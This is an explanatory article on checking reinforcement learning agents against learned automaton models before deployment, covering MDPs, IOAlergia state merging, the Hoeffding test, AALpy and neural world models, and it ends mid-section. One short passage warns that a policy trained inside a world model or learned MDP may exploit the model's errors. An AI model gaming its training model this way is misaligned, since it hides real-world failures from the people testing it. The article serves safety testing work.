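# Testing and verifying reinforcement learning agents against learned automaton models before deployment

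## What is learned, what is tested, and why a model helps

Reinforcement learning trains software to make sequences of decisions. The software, called an agent, acts on a system, receives numerical rewards for its actions, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. An agent with a high average reward can still occasionally take a disastrous action, so anyone planning to put one in charge of a vehicle or a power grid wants evidence about its behaviour beforehand. One way to get such evidence is automata learning, a family of techniques that use a system's observed behaviour to build a finite state model, in effect a small diagram of states and transitions. People can read the model, software can compute probabilities on it, and testers can use it to choose the situations in which to test the agent.

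### Agents, systems and policies

The system, which much of the literature calls the environment, is whatever the agent acts on, such as a machine, a game, a piece of software or a simulator. At each step the agent observes something about the system's condition and chooses an action, the system changes, and the agent observes again. The policy is the rule that maps observations to actions, and is usually a neural network. A trace is the record of alternating observations and actions from one run.

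Such a system is usually described mathematically as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and a transition function P, where P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For each state and available action, these probabilities add up to 1. The definition in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) also includes a reward function and a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Many safety questions need neither of these, but they do need the Markov assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action. If a wet floor dries slowly, "wet" is not quite a state in this sense, because the time since the spill also affects what happens next.

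An MDP leaves the choice of action open. Once a policy fixes that choice, only probabilities remain, and the result is a Markov chain. A Markov chain has a single probability of an accident, whereas an MDP has a range, from the lowest probability that any policy achieves to the highest.

Raw observations are often long lists of sensor readings, so each state of a learned model has a label, a symbol from a finite set that stands for what an observer would see there. *Learning Environment Models with Continuous Stochastic Dynamics* (Tappler, Muškardin and colleagues, 2023) uses deterministic labelled MDPs. Such a model has a single initial state, and no two possible successors of the same state and action share a label. Transitions can still be random, but anyone who watches the labels and actions from the start of a run always knows which state of the model the run has reached.

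### A cart on a wet floor

The running example is an invented cart that starts on dry floor (D). It can move onto wet floor (W), reach its goal (G) or crash (C), and a run ends at G or C. In D and W, the agent chooses whether to drive slowly or fast.

| State now | Action | Next: D | Next: W | Next: G | Next: C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | slow | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| D | fast | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
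| W | slow | 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| W | fast | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Each row describes one action in one state and gives the chances of the four possible next states. In the top row, a cart that drives slowly on dry floor reaches the goal half the time, stays on dry floor four times in ten, and runs onto the wet patch one time in ten. G and C have no rows because nothing happens after them. One possible trace is D, slow, D, slow, W, slow, D, fast, G.

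The table is an MDP. A policy that always takes the same action in a given state keeps one row for D and one for W. There are four such policies, and each turns the table into a Markov chain with two rows. It is not obvious which policy is safest, because driving fast on dry floor is twice as likely per step to hit the wet patch, but driving slowly often leaves the cart where it was, facing the same risk again.

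The requirement is that the probability of a crash, starting from D, is at most 2%. This is a safety property with a probability threshold. In the strict form of a safety property, the system must never enter an unsafe state. Marzari and colleagues write this as the condition that, for every permitted starting state and every time t, the state at time t lies outside the unsafe set. No policy for the cart can meet the strict form, because both actions on dry floor may lead to the wet patch and both actions on the wet patch may end in a crash. The requirement therefore allows a small probability of a crash. In the notation of probabilistic temporal logic, a formal language for statements about runs, the requirement is P≤0.02(◇C), where ◇ means "eventually". The 2% limit applies to the whole run, however long it lasts, whereas the 0.05 and 0.3 in the last column are the chances of a crash in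 a single step from the wet patch.

### Why trial runs and network analysis fall short

The obvious check is to run the agent many times and count the failures. If each run fails independently with probability p, n runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a failure occurs on average once in 10,000 runs, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in 1,000 trial runs. A tester who sees no failures needs about 3/b runs to conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below b. That comes to 149 runs for the cart's 2%, 2,995 for one in a thousand, and about three million for one in a million.

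If crashes did no harm, 149 trial runs would be a modest number, and they would settle the question about the cart without a model. Trial runs become less practical when the tolerable failure rate is very low, when a run is slow or can wreck the equipment, or when the developers keep retraining the agent, since every new policy needs its own runs. The count also holds only for the conditions of the trial. Marzari and colleagues stress that a policy affects which states it meets later, so small errors can accumulate and cause a violation only after a long time, even if each decision looked sound. They conclude that empirical validation alone cannot rule out such failures.

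An alternative is to analyse the neural network directly. A network verifier takes a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and determines whether any of the inputs produces an unsafe output. In the survey's example, a robot has an obstacle straight ahead, and the verifier must show that no sensor reading within the noise bounds makes "forward" the preferred action. For networks built from piecewise-linear units, the exact problem is NP-hard, so in practice the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Exact methods can also be slow at a related task, mapping all the inputs on which a policy chooses wrongly. On VCAS, an aircraft collision-avoidance benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, while an approximate one covered about 90% of the region in 0.3 seconds.

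Even an exact answer of this kind covers one decision at a time. Whether the cart crashes also depends on the floor, so a verifier that follows a run over many steps needs a description of how the system responds. Marzari and colleagues note that most existing methods assume this description is available or can be approximated accurately. Often neither is true, because the supplier keeps the firmware closed or the simulator is too large to analyse, and van Heerdt points out in *An abstract automata learning framework* that writing a model by hand takes an expert a good deal of time. Automata learning is meant to supply the missing description.

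### From Moore's experiments to learned MDPs

The idea of working out a machine's states from the outside goes back to Edward Moore's 1956 paper "Gedanken-experiments on sequential machines". In an experiment in Moore's sense, the experimenter feeds a sequence of inputs into an automaton, records the outputs, and draws conclusions about the inside. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Automata, experiments with* collects the main results. If an automaton has r states, all of them different in behaviour, then for any two of them there is an input sequence of length r − 1 that tells them apart, and no smaller bound holds in general. Every later method has had to work around the fact that no algorithm can identify every automaton when the number of states is unknown. Whatever the experimenter has observed so far, a larger machine could have produced the same outputs and behave differently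 at the next input.

In 1967, E. Mark Gold compared learning from "text", which contains only examples that belong to the unknown language, with learning from an "informant", who also identifies strings that do not belong. According to his abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, text alone is not enough even for the regular languages, the ones that finite automata can recognise. A learner that sees only positive examples may never discover that its guess includes strings outside the language. In 1978, Gold proved that finding the smallest automaton consistent with a given set of positive and negative examples is NP-hard. Practical methods for learning from recordings therefore use efficient heuristics to find good models, which may not be the smallest.

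Dana Angluin's 1987 algorithm, L*, lets the learner ask two kinds of questions about an unknown language. *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*, from the University of Oxford, describes both. In a membership query, the learner asks whether a string belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner proposes a complete automaton and asks whether it is correct; if it isn't, the learner receives a string that the automaton gets wrong. With both kinds of query, L* finds the exact automaton after a number of queries that grows only polynomially. On a real machine, testers can answer a membership query by running an input sequence and noting the output. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a black box, so practitioners substitute a batch of tests, which brings back Moore's obstacle.

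Automata learning is still divided into passive and active methods. *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (Muškardin, 2024) describes them as modelling a system "either by interaction or from provided data". Passive learning uses recorded traces, which suits systems that already keep logs or would be dangerous to experiment on. In active learning, the learner chooses which experiments to run, so someone must be able to reset and control the system.

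All this concerned machines that always give the same output to the same inputs, which the cart does not. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2012) extended model learning to systems that involve both chance and a choice of action. They adapted ALERGIA, a 1994 algorithm for probabilistic automata, to learn a deterministic labelled MDP from traces by merging points in the recordings whose continuations are statistically alike. Their case study was a simulated slot machine with three reels, on which the player chooses the reel to spin. They then gave the learned model and the true one to PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, which computes the probability of a stated property for a given model. With more data, the highest and lowest chances of winning each prize in the learned model approached the true ones. *L\*-Based Learning of Markov Decision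 Processes (Extended Version)* (2019) extended Angluin's approach to MDPs.

Mao and colleagues give two reasons to learn a model instead of estimating the same probabilities from sampled runs. The first is that sampling an MDP is not well defined until something decides the actions. This reason does not apply when there is one finished agent to check, because its policy decides every action. The second is that a learned model can be used to check other properties without new runs. It can also be used to check other policies, so somebody who has learned the cart's four rows can examine all four policies, including any that later training might produce. Tappler and colleagues use their models similarly. They compute the chance of completing the task for any state and action, and can compare an agent's choice with the alternatives.

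### Testing, verification and the reach of a proof

Testing means running the agent in chosen situations and recording its failures. A tester might repeatedly place the cart on the wet patch and watch what the agent does. If the real cart crashes, the tester has found a real failure, even if the model that suggested the test was poor. A series of tests without a crash supports only the kind of statistical conclusion described above.

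Verification means showing that a property holds for all behaviour a model allows. For the cart, an analyst would look up the agent's action in D and in W, keep the two matching rows of the table, and calculate the probability of ever reaching C. The calculation covers every possible run, including those too rare to observe in testing.

However, this proof is a calculation about the table. A proof about a learned model applies to the real system only as far as the two agree. If the real chance of a crash when driving slowly on the wet patch were 0.15, instead of the 0.05 in the table, the proof would still be valid for the table, but the real cart might break the 2% limit.

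Mao and colleagues deliberately created a case of this. They altered their slot machine so that the second reel had two kinds of bar symbol, which looked identical to the player but changed the odds on the other reels. This broke the assumption that successors of the same state and action carry different labels. The learned models still approximated the overall chances of each prize and the best expected winnings well. But when the first two reels showed bars and the third was still to spin, the highest chance of completing three bars was 0.30 on the real machine, compared with about 0.07 in the model learned for the four-spin game and between 0.03 and 0.05 in the models for longer games. If three bars had represented a crash, a model that looked accurate overall would have understated the danger in that position at least fourfold.

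## Choosing what to model and what the model will decide

Before collecting any data, a tester needs to settle which part of the system to model and what the model will be used to decide, because the kind of model to learn depends largely on those two choices. For example, the slot-machine model that understated a danger fourfold would have done little harm to a tester who used it only to find where to look for problems, but it would have badly misled anyone who approved an agent on its figures alone.

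### The system, the agent, or both together

An environment model, such as the cart's table, describes how the system responds to each action without specifying which action the agent takes. An analyst can combine it with any agent, including a retrained one, because changing the agent's network doesn't change the floor.

However, the data used to build the model may not cover the new agent's behaviour. Tappler and colleagues begin with 2,500 runs of an already trained agent, so their first model best describes the situations that this agent gets into. If the recorded cart never drove fast on the wet patch, that row of the table is empty, and the model cannot predict what happens to a retrained agent that does. The agent also reads raw sensor values, while the model has only labels. If the agent sometimes drives fast and sometimes slowly on floor that the model labels "wet", no single row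 describes its behaviour there.

A closed-loop model, which describes the agent and the system running together, avoids this second problem because the recorded frequencies already include the agent's choices. Testers can learn it from ordinary logs without controlling the actions. For a cart that always drives slowly, the model has one row for D and one for W. It can also help with rare events. From dry floor, this cart crashes only after a one-in-ten step onto the wet patch and then a one-in-twenty step into the crash. A few hundred visits to each state give a rough estimate of both probabilities, and the model combines them, provided that the next state depends only on the present one. A closed-loop model cannot show whether a different action would have prevented the crash. If the agent is retrained, testers have to learn the model again from new runs.

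The third option is to model the agent alone, by feeding it sequences of observations and recording its actions. This takes little effort, and nothing can crash. For an agent without memory and a system with few labels, the result is a list of the action for each label: slow on D, slow on W. An automaton becomes useful when earlier observations affect the present action, as they can in a recurrent neural network or an agent built on a language model. Muškardin learned automata from recurrent networks trained on regular languages. Such a model can show whether the agent slows down after two wet readings in a row, or where a new version behaves differently from the old one. It cannot give the probability of a crash, because it does not include the floor. Retraining makes it out of date too, although comparing the models from before and after is a good way to see what the retraining changed.

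### Steering the tests or giving the verdict

Testers can use a model to choose which situations to test. They bring the real system into each chosen situation, run the agent and observe the result. Differential testing, which runs two agents from the same situation and compares their results, can use a model in this way. If the model wrongly marks a situation as dangerous, the testers waste some runs, but if it wrongly marks one as safe, they may never test it and may miss a real failure. The model's errors cannot turn a crash into a pass in any run the testers carry out, because the result comes from the real system.

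Alternatively, the verdict can come from the model itself, as when a model checker computes a policy's crash probability. Errors in the model then directly affect the verdict. For a cart that always drives slowly, the crash probability computed from the table is about 1%. If the wet patch were three times as dangerous as the table indicates, as in the earlier example, the true probability would be about 3%, and the analyst would have approved a cart that breaks the requirement.

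A model's prediction that an agent will fail is easier to check than a prediction that it is safe. When the model predicts a crash, testers can often try to reproduce it on the real system. When it predicts that crashes are very rare, there is no particular run to reproduce, so testers can trust the prediction only as far as they have evidence that the model is accurate. It therefore makes sense to require much more accuracy from a model used to approve agents than from one used to suggest tests.

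### Choosing a formalism

The simplest choice is a deterministic machine, such as a Mealy machine, which produces an output for each input and always responds to the same inputs in the same way. It suits communication protocols and much ordinary software, but not the cart, because driving slowly on dry floor has three possible results and a learner that allows only one would treat the records as contradictory. Rounding continuous readings into a few classes doesn't solve the problem. Tappler and colleagues point out that earlier methods of this kind produced deterministic automata with an exploding number of states.

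If several results are possible but their frequencies don't matter, a transition system is enough. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines it by its states, actions, initial states, labels and possible transitions (s, a, s′). An analyst can use it to check that the cart never crashes, but needs an MDP to check the 2% limit because that involves probabilities.

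A stochastic Mealy machine also has probabilities and a choice of action, but it attaches its labels to transitions instead of states. Suppose the cart's wheels sometimes squeal as it arrives on dry floor, and the squeal doesn't affect what happens next. A labelled MDP needs two dry states, one for arriving with a squeal and one for without, because each state has a single label. A stochastic Mealy machine needs only one dry state. Both can express the same behaviour, but a smaller model usually takes less data to learn. Muškardin developed an algorithm that learns such machines by querying the system.

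These models measure time only by counting steps. A timed automaton adds continuously running clocks that transitions can test and reset. It can express that the floor dries 30 seconds after a spill, or that the agent must brake within half a second. The basic version has no probabilities, so it cannot express the 2% limit. For short delays, an MDP can imitate a clock with extra states such as "wet for one step" and "wet for two steps". Hybrid automata also describe how continuous quantities such as speed change, but Tappler and colleagues note that most questions about them are undecidable, so no algorithm can answer them in every case.

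### Plain runs and failure predictors

Trial runs are enough, without an automaton of any kind, when there is only one finished agent to test and its runs are harmless and use few resources. They require only a simulator or a safe place to run the real system, and they carry no risk of modelling error.

*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) argues that randomly chosen runs are unlikely to expose failures, so developers may overestimate their agent. The paper's tool, Indago, trains a classifier to predict failure from the agent's training log, which records the configuration of each episode and whether the agent failed. In a parking task, for example, the configuration consists of the car's position and heading, the target space and the spaces that other cars occupy. Indago then searches for new configurations with a high predicted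 chance of failure, at each step changing the details that most affect the prediction. It runs the trained agent only in the configurations where predicted failure is most likely.

On parking, a walking humanoid and a self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures than an earlier method, which also used a failure predictor but applied it to a large random sample of configurations. The failures were also 78% more diverse on average. Indago uses its predictor to steer the search, so every failure it reports is real, at least in the simulator, but finding none proves little. Manganaris and colleagues make the same distinction between model checking and falsification, which searches for a violation and gives no guarantee when the search fails.

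Indago needs a training log and an environment whose starting conditions the tester can set, but it does not need labels for what happens during a run. As a result, its classifier links a starting configuration to a failure without describing the steps in between. If a car hits a neighbouring car while parking, an automaton could show the sequence of states that led to the collision and the point at which another action would have helped.

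### Neural world models

An automaton needs a manageable set of labels. The control tasks that Tappler and colleagues modelled have two to eight sensor values, and the learned models have 213 to 1,122 states. Each experiment took 60 to 90 minutes on a laptop. A robot that folds boxes using camera images has far more input, and it is hard to say in advance which labels would matter.

For such robots, researchers now use neural world models, which are networks, usually video generators, that predict what the cameras will show after each action. The policy acts on the generated images as if they were real. The appeal is that testing on real robots takes a lot of human time. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 100 human hours for 2,500 runs. But building a world model takes a lot of data and computing power. The one in that paper used more than 12,000 hours of training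 data and 32 data-centre processors.

Most studies measure agreement with real trials by the Pearson correlation between predicted and actual success rates, which is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), from Google DeepMind, used more than 1,600 real trials of eight policies. The simulator ranked the policies correctly on familiar tasks. When the team changed the background or the objects, its predictions for the best policy correlated at 0.86 with the real results across the kinds of change. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports 0.88 across varied policies, and *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies in 90 matched sessions. In that last experiment, the network received the opening image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not have to react to generated images,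 where errors can build up.

A high correlation is good evidence about which policy is better, but weaker evidence about whether a policy is good enough. Predicted success rates of 50%, 60% and 70% correlate perfectly with real ones of 70%, 80% and 90%. The Veo simulator did predict success rates that were too low. Several studies report overestimates, which are more dangerous. Ma and colleagues found that competing models often overestimated success because the generated videos looked plausible even when the robot's actions were poor, though their own model came closer to the real rates. *GroundedDream* (2026) reports that two of the world models it tested overestimated weaker policies in particular, which hid the differences between weak and strong ones.

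*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence, comparing seven world models with a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. Across five policies on 20 tasks, the best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.597 with the simulator's, while rerunning the simulator gave 0.942. For the stage of the task at which policies failed, no model exceeded 0.095. When a policy's success rate dropped sharply between two similar scenes, the world models understated the change in 95.2% of comparisons. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees cut the success rate from 100% to 0%, but four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted a fall of only 20 percentage points.

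These results are discouraging for safety checks, because a tester wants to find the conditions under which an agent starts to fail. World models look more useful for choosing which real tests to run. The Google DeepMind team edited hazards into its scenes and found that, when told to grab a red block quickly, the robot touched a person's hand in the generated video. The team then set up the scene with real props and saw the same behaviour. But the episodes lasted only eight seconds, people had to score the videos, and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere.

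Retraining an agent on a learned model adds a further risk. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) warns that a policy trained inside a world model may learn to exploit the model's errors, for instance by relying on contacts that would not occur in reality. A policy trained on a learned MDP can likewise exploit a transition probability that is too favourable. A model is therefore a poor choice for testing an agent that was trained on it.

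### Training on one model and judging on another

*CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) describes a platform that trains agents to defend computer networks, for example by blocking suspicious traffic, and keeps training separate from evaluation. The platform first builds a digital twin, a virtual copy of the network that runs the same software and configuration, and stages attacks on it. It uses the measurements to estimate a model, such as an MDP, and trains the agent on that model. It then evaluates the agent on the twin. The operators collect more data and repeat the process until the results are satisfactory, and the agent can then go into the real network.

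The separation is also practical because training needs thousands of actions, and an attack or a reconfiguration can take several minutes in the twin but milliseconds in the model. Unlike in automata learning, however, people define the states in CSLE's published examples, and the probabilities come from data. In the traffic-blocking example, the main states are "no intrusion" and "intrusion". The defender sees only alerts and login attempts, which also occur in normal operation, so the model has to be a partially observable MDP, in which the current state is hidden. Hammar estimated how often the alerts occur from 21,000 measurements of 30 seconds each, about a week of operation.

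Hammar then introduced errors into the model. In the twin, an intrusion begins with probability 0.01 per step, and he trained defenders on models with other probabilities. Small errors noticeably changed the predicted performance, but the resulting defenders did almost equally well in the twin. A model can therefore be good enough to train an agent without reliably predicting how well that agent will perform.

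A bound in the same paper can guarantee little about predicted rewards even when the modelling error is small. If, for every state and action, the differences between the model's transition probabilities and the true ones add up to at most α, the predicted and true total rewards differ by at most αγβ/(1 − γ)², where β is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step and γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, as in Hammar's experiments, β = 1 and α = 0.01, the bound is 99, almost as large as the maximum possible total discounted reward of 100. Hammar calls the bound conservative, and the actual error may be far smaller, but only measurements can establish that.

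In CSLE the measurements come from the twin, where the agents performed slightly worse than in the model. The twin stands in for a production network. Hammar did not test the agents in a real one for safety and operational reasons, so how well they would perform there is unknown.

### Matching the model to the question

The table pairs common situations with a reasonable choice and the conclusion that a good result would support.

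| Situation | Reasonable choice | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| One finished agent; runs are cheap and harmless | Plain runs | A statistical limit on the failure rate under the trial conditions |
| Logs of one agent at work; no control over its actions | Closed-loop model | Probabilities for that agent until retraining, if the model is accurate |
| Several agents or frequent retraining; a few labels suffice | Environment model, usually an MDP | Probabilities for any agent that stays within well-recorded states and actions, if the model is accurate |
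| An agent with memory; the question concerns only its choices | Model of the agent alone | Conclusions about its responses, but not their consequences |
| Deadlines or elapsed time matter | Timed automaton | Conclusions about timing, if the model is accurate |
| Failures depend on the starting conditions; a training log exists | Failure predictor such as Indago, followed by real runs | Little if no failure turns up; any failure found is real |
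| Camera images with no obvious labels | Neural world model, followed by real trials | A provisional ranking of policies and a list of situations to test |

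## Learning a model from recorded runs

IOAlergia, Mao and colleagues' adaptation of Alergia, is the standard algorithm for learning an MDP from recorded traces. *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method* (Carrasco and Oncina, 1994) introduced Alergia for traces that contain outputs but no actions, so it suits closed-loop models. IOAlergia also uses the action before each output, so it suits environment models. Both algorithms start with a model that reproduces the recordings exactly, then simplify it by merging states that behave alike.

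### From traces to a tree

Suppose a tester records 1,500 runs of the cart. In 1,000 runs, the cart starts with a slow step, which leaves it on dry floor in 400, on the wet patch in 100 and at the goal in 500. In the other 500 runs, the cart starts with a fast step, which leaves it on the wet patch in 100 and at the goal in 400.

IOAlergia arranges these runs in a tree whose root is the starting label, D. Each node has a branch for every pair of action and next label that followed it in the recordings, with a count of the runs that took it. Runs that begin alike share a path until they differ, so each node represents one history, such as "D, slow, W".

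Dividing each count by the total for its action would already turn the tree into an MDP. A slow first step, for example, would reach the wet patch with probability 100/1,000, or 10%. But the tree has no loops, so it cannot describe a run longer than the longest recording, and many of its outer nodes are based on only one or two runs. The tree can also be very large. In the largest slot-machine experiment by Mao and colleagues, 180,755 traces produced a tree of 1,135,055 nodes. Merging reduced it to 1,727 states, the same number as in the real machine.

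### Merging nodes into states

IOAlergia starts with the root as its only confirmed state. The candidates are the nodes one step away from a confirmed state. The algorithm takes them in a fixed order and compares each one with the confirmed states. If it finds a compatible state, it merges the candidate into that state. Otherwise the candidate becomes a confirmed state, and the nodes directly after it become candidates. When no candidates remain, the algorithm divides the counts by their totals to get probabilities.

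Two nodes are compatible if they have the same label, if each action leads to each next label with similar frequency from both nodes, and if every pair of matching successors is compatible too. Comparing successors is necessary because two situations can look alike for one step and differ later. When the system refuses an action, the recording shows an error label, which helps separate situations where the action is available from those where it isn't.

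In the cart's tree, the node "D, slow, D" has the same label as the root. Suppose 250 of its 400 runs continue with another slow step, and 30 of those (12%) reach the wet patch, compared with 10% at the root. If the other frequencies are as close, IOAlergia merges the node into the root. The branch that led to the node now loops back to the root, and IOAlergia adds the two nodes' counts, so 130 of 1,250 slow steps from dry floor (10.4%) reached the wet patch. "D, slow, W" and "D, slow, G" have new labels, so they become states. "D, fast, G" merges into the goal state. IOAlergia still has to compare "D, fast, W" with "D, slow, W".

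A learned model can have the right states but inaccurate probabilities. Muškardin gives the example of a coffee machine that, once paid, delivers coffee 90% of the time. IOAlergia recovered the machine's three states from a handful of traces, but only seven of the recorded button presses could be used to estimate that probability. Six of them produced coffee, so the learned probability was 6/7, or about 86%.

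### The Hoeffding test

To decide whether two frequencies are similar, IOAlergia uses a test based on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose a given label followed an action in f₁ of n₁ tries at one node and in f₂ of n₂ tries at the other. The frequencies count as different if

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/a)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

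The parameter a sets the significance level, which limits the risk of separating two nodes that belong together. Mao, Chen and colleagues note in a longer version of their work that the actual level is 2a. A smaller a raises the limit on the right-hand side, so the algorithm merges more nodes and returns a smaller model.

Suppose that a cart keeps sliding if it drives onto the wet patch fast. If it then drives slowly, it crashes 30% of the time, while a cart that arrived slowly crashes 5% of the time. Both situations have the label "wet". The 1,500 runs contain 100 arrivals of each kind, so with a = 0.05 the limit is 1.358 × (0.1 + 0.1), or 0.27. The observed difference of 0.25 is below the limit, so IOAlergia merges the two nodes. The model then has a single wet state with 35 crashes in 200 visits, a crash probability of 17.5%. With twice as many runs, there are 200 arrivals of each kind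 and the limit falls to 0.19, so IOAlergia keeps the nodes separate.

| Visits to each node | Limit with a = 0.05 | Limit with a = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.86 | 1.23 |
| 100 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 200 | 0.19 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Observed frequencies also vary by chance. If the nodes' true crash rates are 5% and 30%, the test merges them about 70% of the time when each has 100 visits, and about 5% of the time when each has 200.

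The test needs many more visits to separate two nodes when their frequencies are close. If the frequencies differ by d, it needs more than 2 ln(2/a)/d² visits to each node. That is 119 visits for a difference of 0.25, but about 18,400 for a difference of 0.02, which is equal to the cart's entire permitted risk.

The test also passes two nodes when there is too little data to tell them apart. With a = 0.05, two nodes with seven or fewer visits each always pass, even if every visit to one ended in a crash and no visit to the other did. If no recorded run includes a particular action at one of the nodes, the comparison for that action passes automatically. After the merge, the model's probabilities for that action come entirely from the other node, but the finished model doesn't show this.

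After merging nodes, IOAlergia still runs later tests on the original counts from the tree and uses the combined counts only for the final probabilities. The combined counts are larger and would make the tests more sensitive, but Mao, Chen and colleagues explain that samples combined because they passed a similarity test are no longer independent, and the statistical argument behind the Hoeffding test requires independence. When they tried both versions, the models and running times differed only slightly.

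### Recovering hidden states

When the two wet nodes stay separate, the model has two states labeled "wet", one that follows a slow step and one that follows a fast step. The model therefore contains information that no single observation shows. Tappler and colleagues' models of control tasks benefit in the same way. Their labels come from clusters of similar sensor readings, and IOAlergia splits a cluster into several states if its readings have different futures.

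A wrong merge can make an agent look more dangerous or safer than it is. In a model with the single wet state from the 1,500 runs and otherwise exact probabilities, a cart that always drives slowly appears to crash in 3.4% of runs. The true figure is 1.0%, so the tester would reject a safe cart. The tester would also underestimate the risk of a dangerous cart that drives fast on dry floor and slowly on the wet patch, which appears to crash in 4.2% of runs but actually crashes in 7.0%.

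Merging can recover a hidden state only if the recorded history reveals it. The sliding cart's trace contains the fast step that caused the slide, so merging can recover the sliding state. On the slot machine with two identical-looking bar symbols, the trace does not determine which bar is showing. For the four-spin game, the real machine had 510 states, but the learned model had 437, the same number as for the machine with only one kind of bar. Increasing the data from about 5,800 to 46,000 traces did not change the number of learned states.

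### Choosing the parameter and the amount of data

Mao and colleagues choose the value of a by learning a model for each of several values and keeping the model with the highest Bayesian information criterion (BIC). The BIC is log P(S) − ½k log N, where P(S) is the probability that the model gives to the recorded labels, N is the number of recorded symbols, and k is the product of the numbers of states, actions and labels. The score is higher for models that fit the recordings better and lower for larger models.

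The best values of a depended on the data. For the four-spin slot machine, any a from 0.002 to 0.125 gave the best score at every sample size. For the largest data set, from the ten-spin game, the best range was 0.00006 to 0.004. This is probably because a larger tree requires many more comparisons, each of which may separate two nodes by mistake, so a has to be smaller.

The BIC gives no special weight to crashes, which is a drawback for safety work. With two actions and four labels, each extra state in the cart's model adds a penalty of ½ × 8 × ln N, or about 38 points for 14,000 recorded symbols. Keeping the two wet nodes apart, with 200 visits each, improves the fit by only about 24 points. The BIC therefore favours merging them, which averages their crash risks, although the Hoeffding test with a = 0.05 would keep them apart. Testers can guard against this by learning models with several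 values of a and checking whether the crash probability changes much between them.

The slot-machine experiments show roughly how many traces are needed to learn a model. IOAlergia found 436 of the four-spin machine's 437 states from 5,832 traces, and all of them from 23,246. The ten-spin machine, with 1,727 states, took between 46,000 and 72,000 traces. These cases are favourable because each label showed all three reels and the number of spins so far, which left the algorithm little to infer. A system with less informative labels may need far more data per state.

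### AALpy

The most convenient implementation is AALpy, an open-source Python library from Graz University of Technology. It takes a list of traces and returns an MDP, a Markov chain or a stochastic Mealy machine. It can also export MDPs to the model checker PRISM. AALpy sets a to 0.05 by default, which is outside the best range for the ten-spin game even at the smallest sample size that Mao and colleagues tried.

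von Berg and Aichernig (2025), in *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, describe a newer part of the library that lets users write their own merging rules in a few lines of code. They tried several rules on a simulated car alarm with a fault: when the car was locked but open, the alarm failed to register a closing door 10% of the time. The data consisted of 200 traces of 10 to 20 random inputs.

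Standard IOAlergia merged too much and returned a model with one state too few. A variant that prioritized the merges with the most evidence, and tested the merged groups instead of the original nodes, made only one mistake. It merged the faulty armed state with the one in which the alarm worked properly, so the model contained less information about how to reproduce the fault. Adding a rule against merging states that differed in whether the car was locked or open gave the same result. Another algorithm, designed for deterministic systems with recording errors, treated the fault as noise and returned a model of a perfectly working alarm. With enough data, IOAlergia and its variants all found the correct structure. With less data, the detail most easily lost was the rare fault, which is usually what a safety tester is looking for.

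Computing time rarely limits this kind of learning. Carrasco and Oncina (1999) showed in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time* that the running time of their class of algorithms grows linearly with the size of the sample. Muškardin measured the same linear growth in AALpy, using 1,000 to 50,000 traces of 5 to 30 steps each from a random 50-state MDP. With 50,000 traces, building the tree and merging its nodes took seconds and used at most about 600 megabytes of memory. PyPy, a faster version of Python, cut the time by a factor of 1.5 to 3.

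Von Berg and Aichernig used PyPy on an ordinary laptop to learn deterministic automata with well over a thousand states from several hundred thousand traces in a few minutes. Their implementation was about seven times slower than LearnLib, a Java library, on a standard benchmark for such automata. But LearnLib focuses on deterministic systems, so it is not a substitute when the tester needs an MDP.

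### What convergence guarantees

Mao and colleagues state that, as the number of traces grows without limit, the structure of the model IOAlergia learns becomes equivalent to that of the true system, and its transition probabilities approach the true ones. With probability 1, the highest and lowest probabilities of any property in linear temporal logic also approach their true values. This logic describes single runs, so it can express "the cart eventually crashes", the event in the cart's 2% requirement.

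The result does not extend to PCTL, a logic whose formulas can set probability limits on later states, such as "the cart eventually reaches a state from which the risk of a crash is at least 30%". If the true risk in that state is exactly 30%, a tiny error in the learned probability can make the statement false in the learned model, however many traces there are.

The guarantee requires the true system to be a deterministic labelled MDP, which the slot machine with two identical-looking bars is not. The recording must also be "fair", meaning that whatever chooses the actions keeps trying every action in every state. The length of each recording must have no upper limit and must not depend on what happens during it. A supervisor who stops a run whenever a crash looks likely breaks this last condition and removes the most dangerous sequences from the data. Stopping at an actual crash is acceptable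 if crashes have their own label and nothing happens afterwards, as with the cart.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem does not establish how accurate a model is after any particular number of traces. A tester with 1,500 runs therefore needs separate evidence that the model is good enough, such as confidence intervals on the probabilities.

### Actions that the recordings lack

In practice, the fairness condition causes the most trouble, because logs usually come from an agent or human operator who avoids actions that seem bad, and a different agent may choose those actions.

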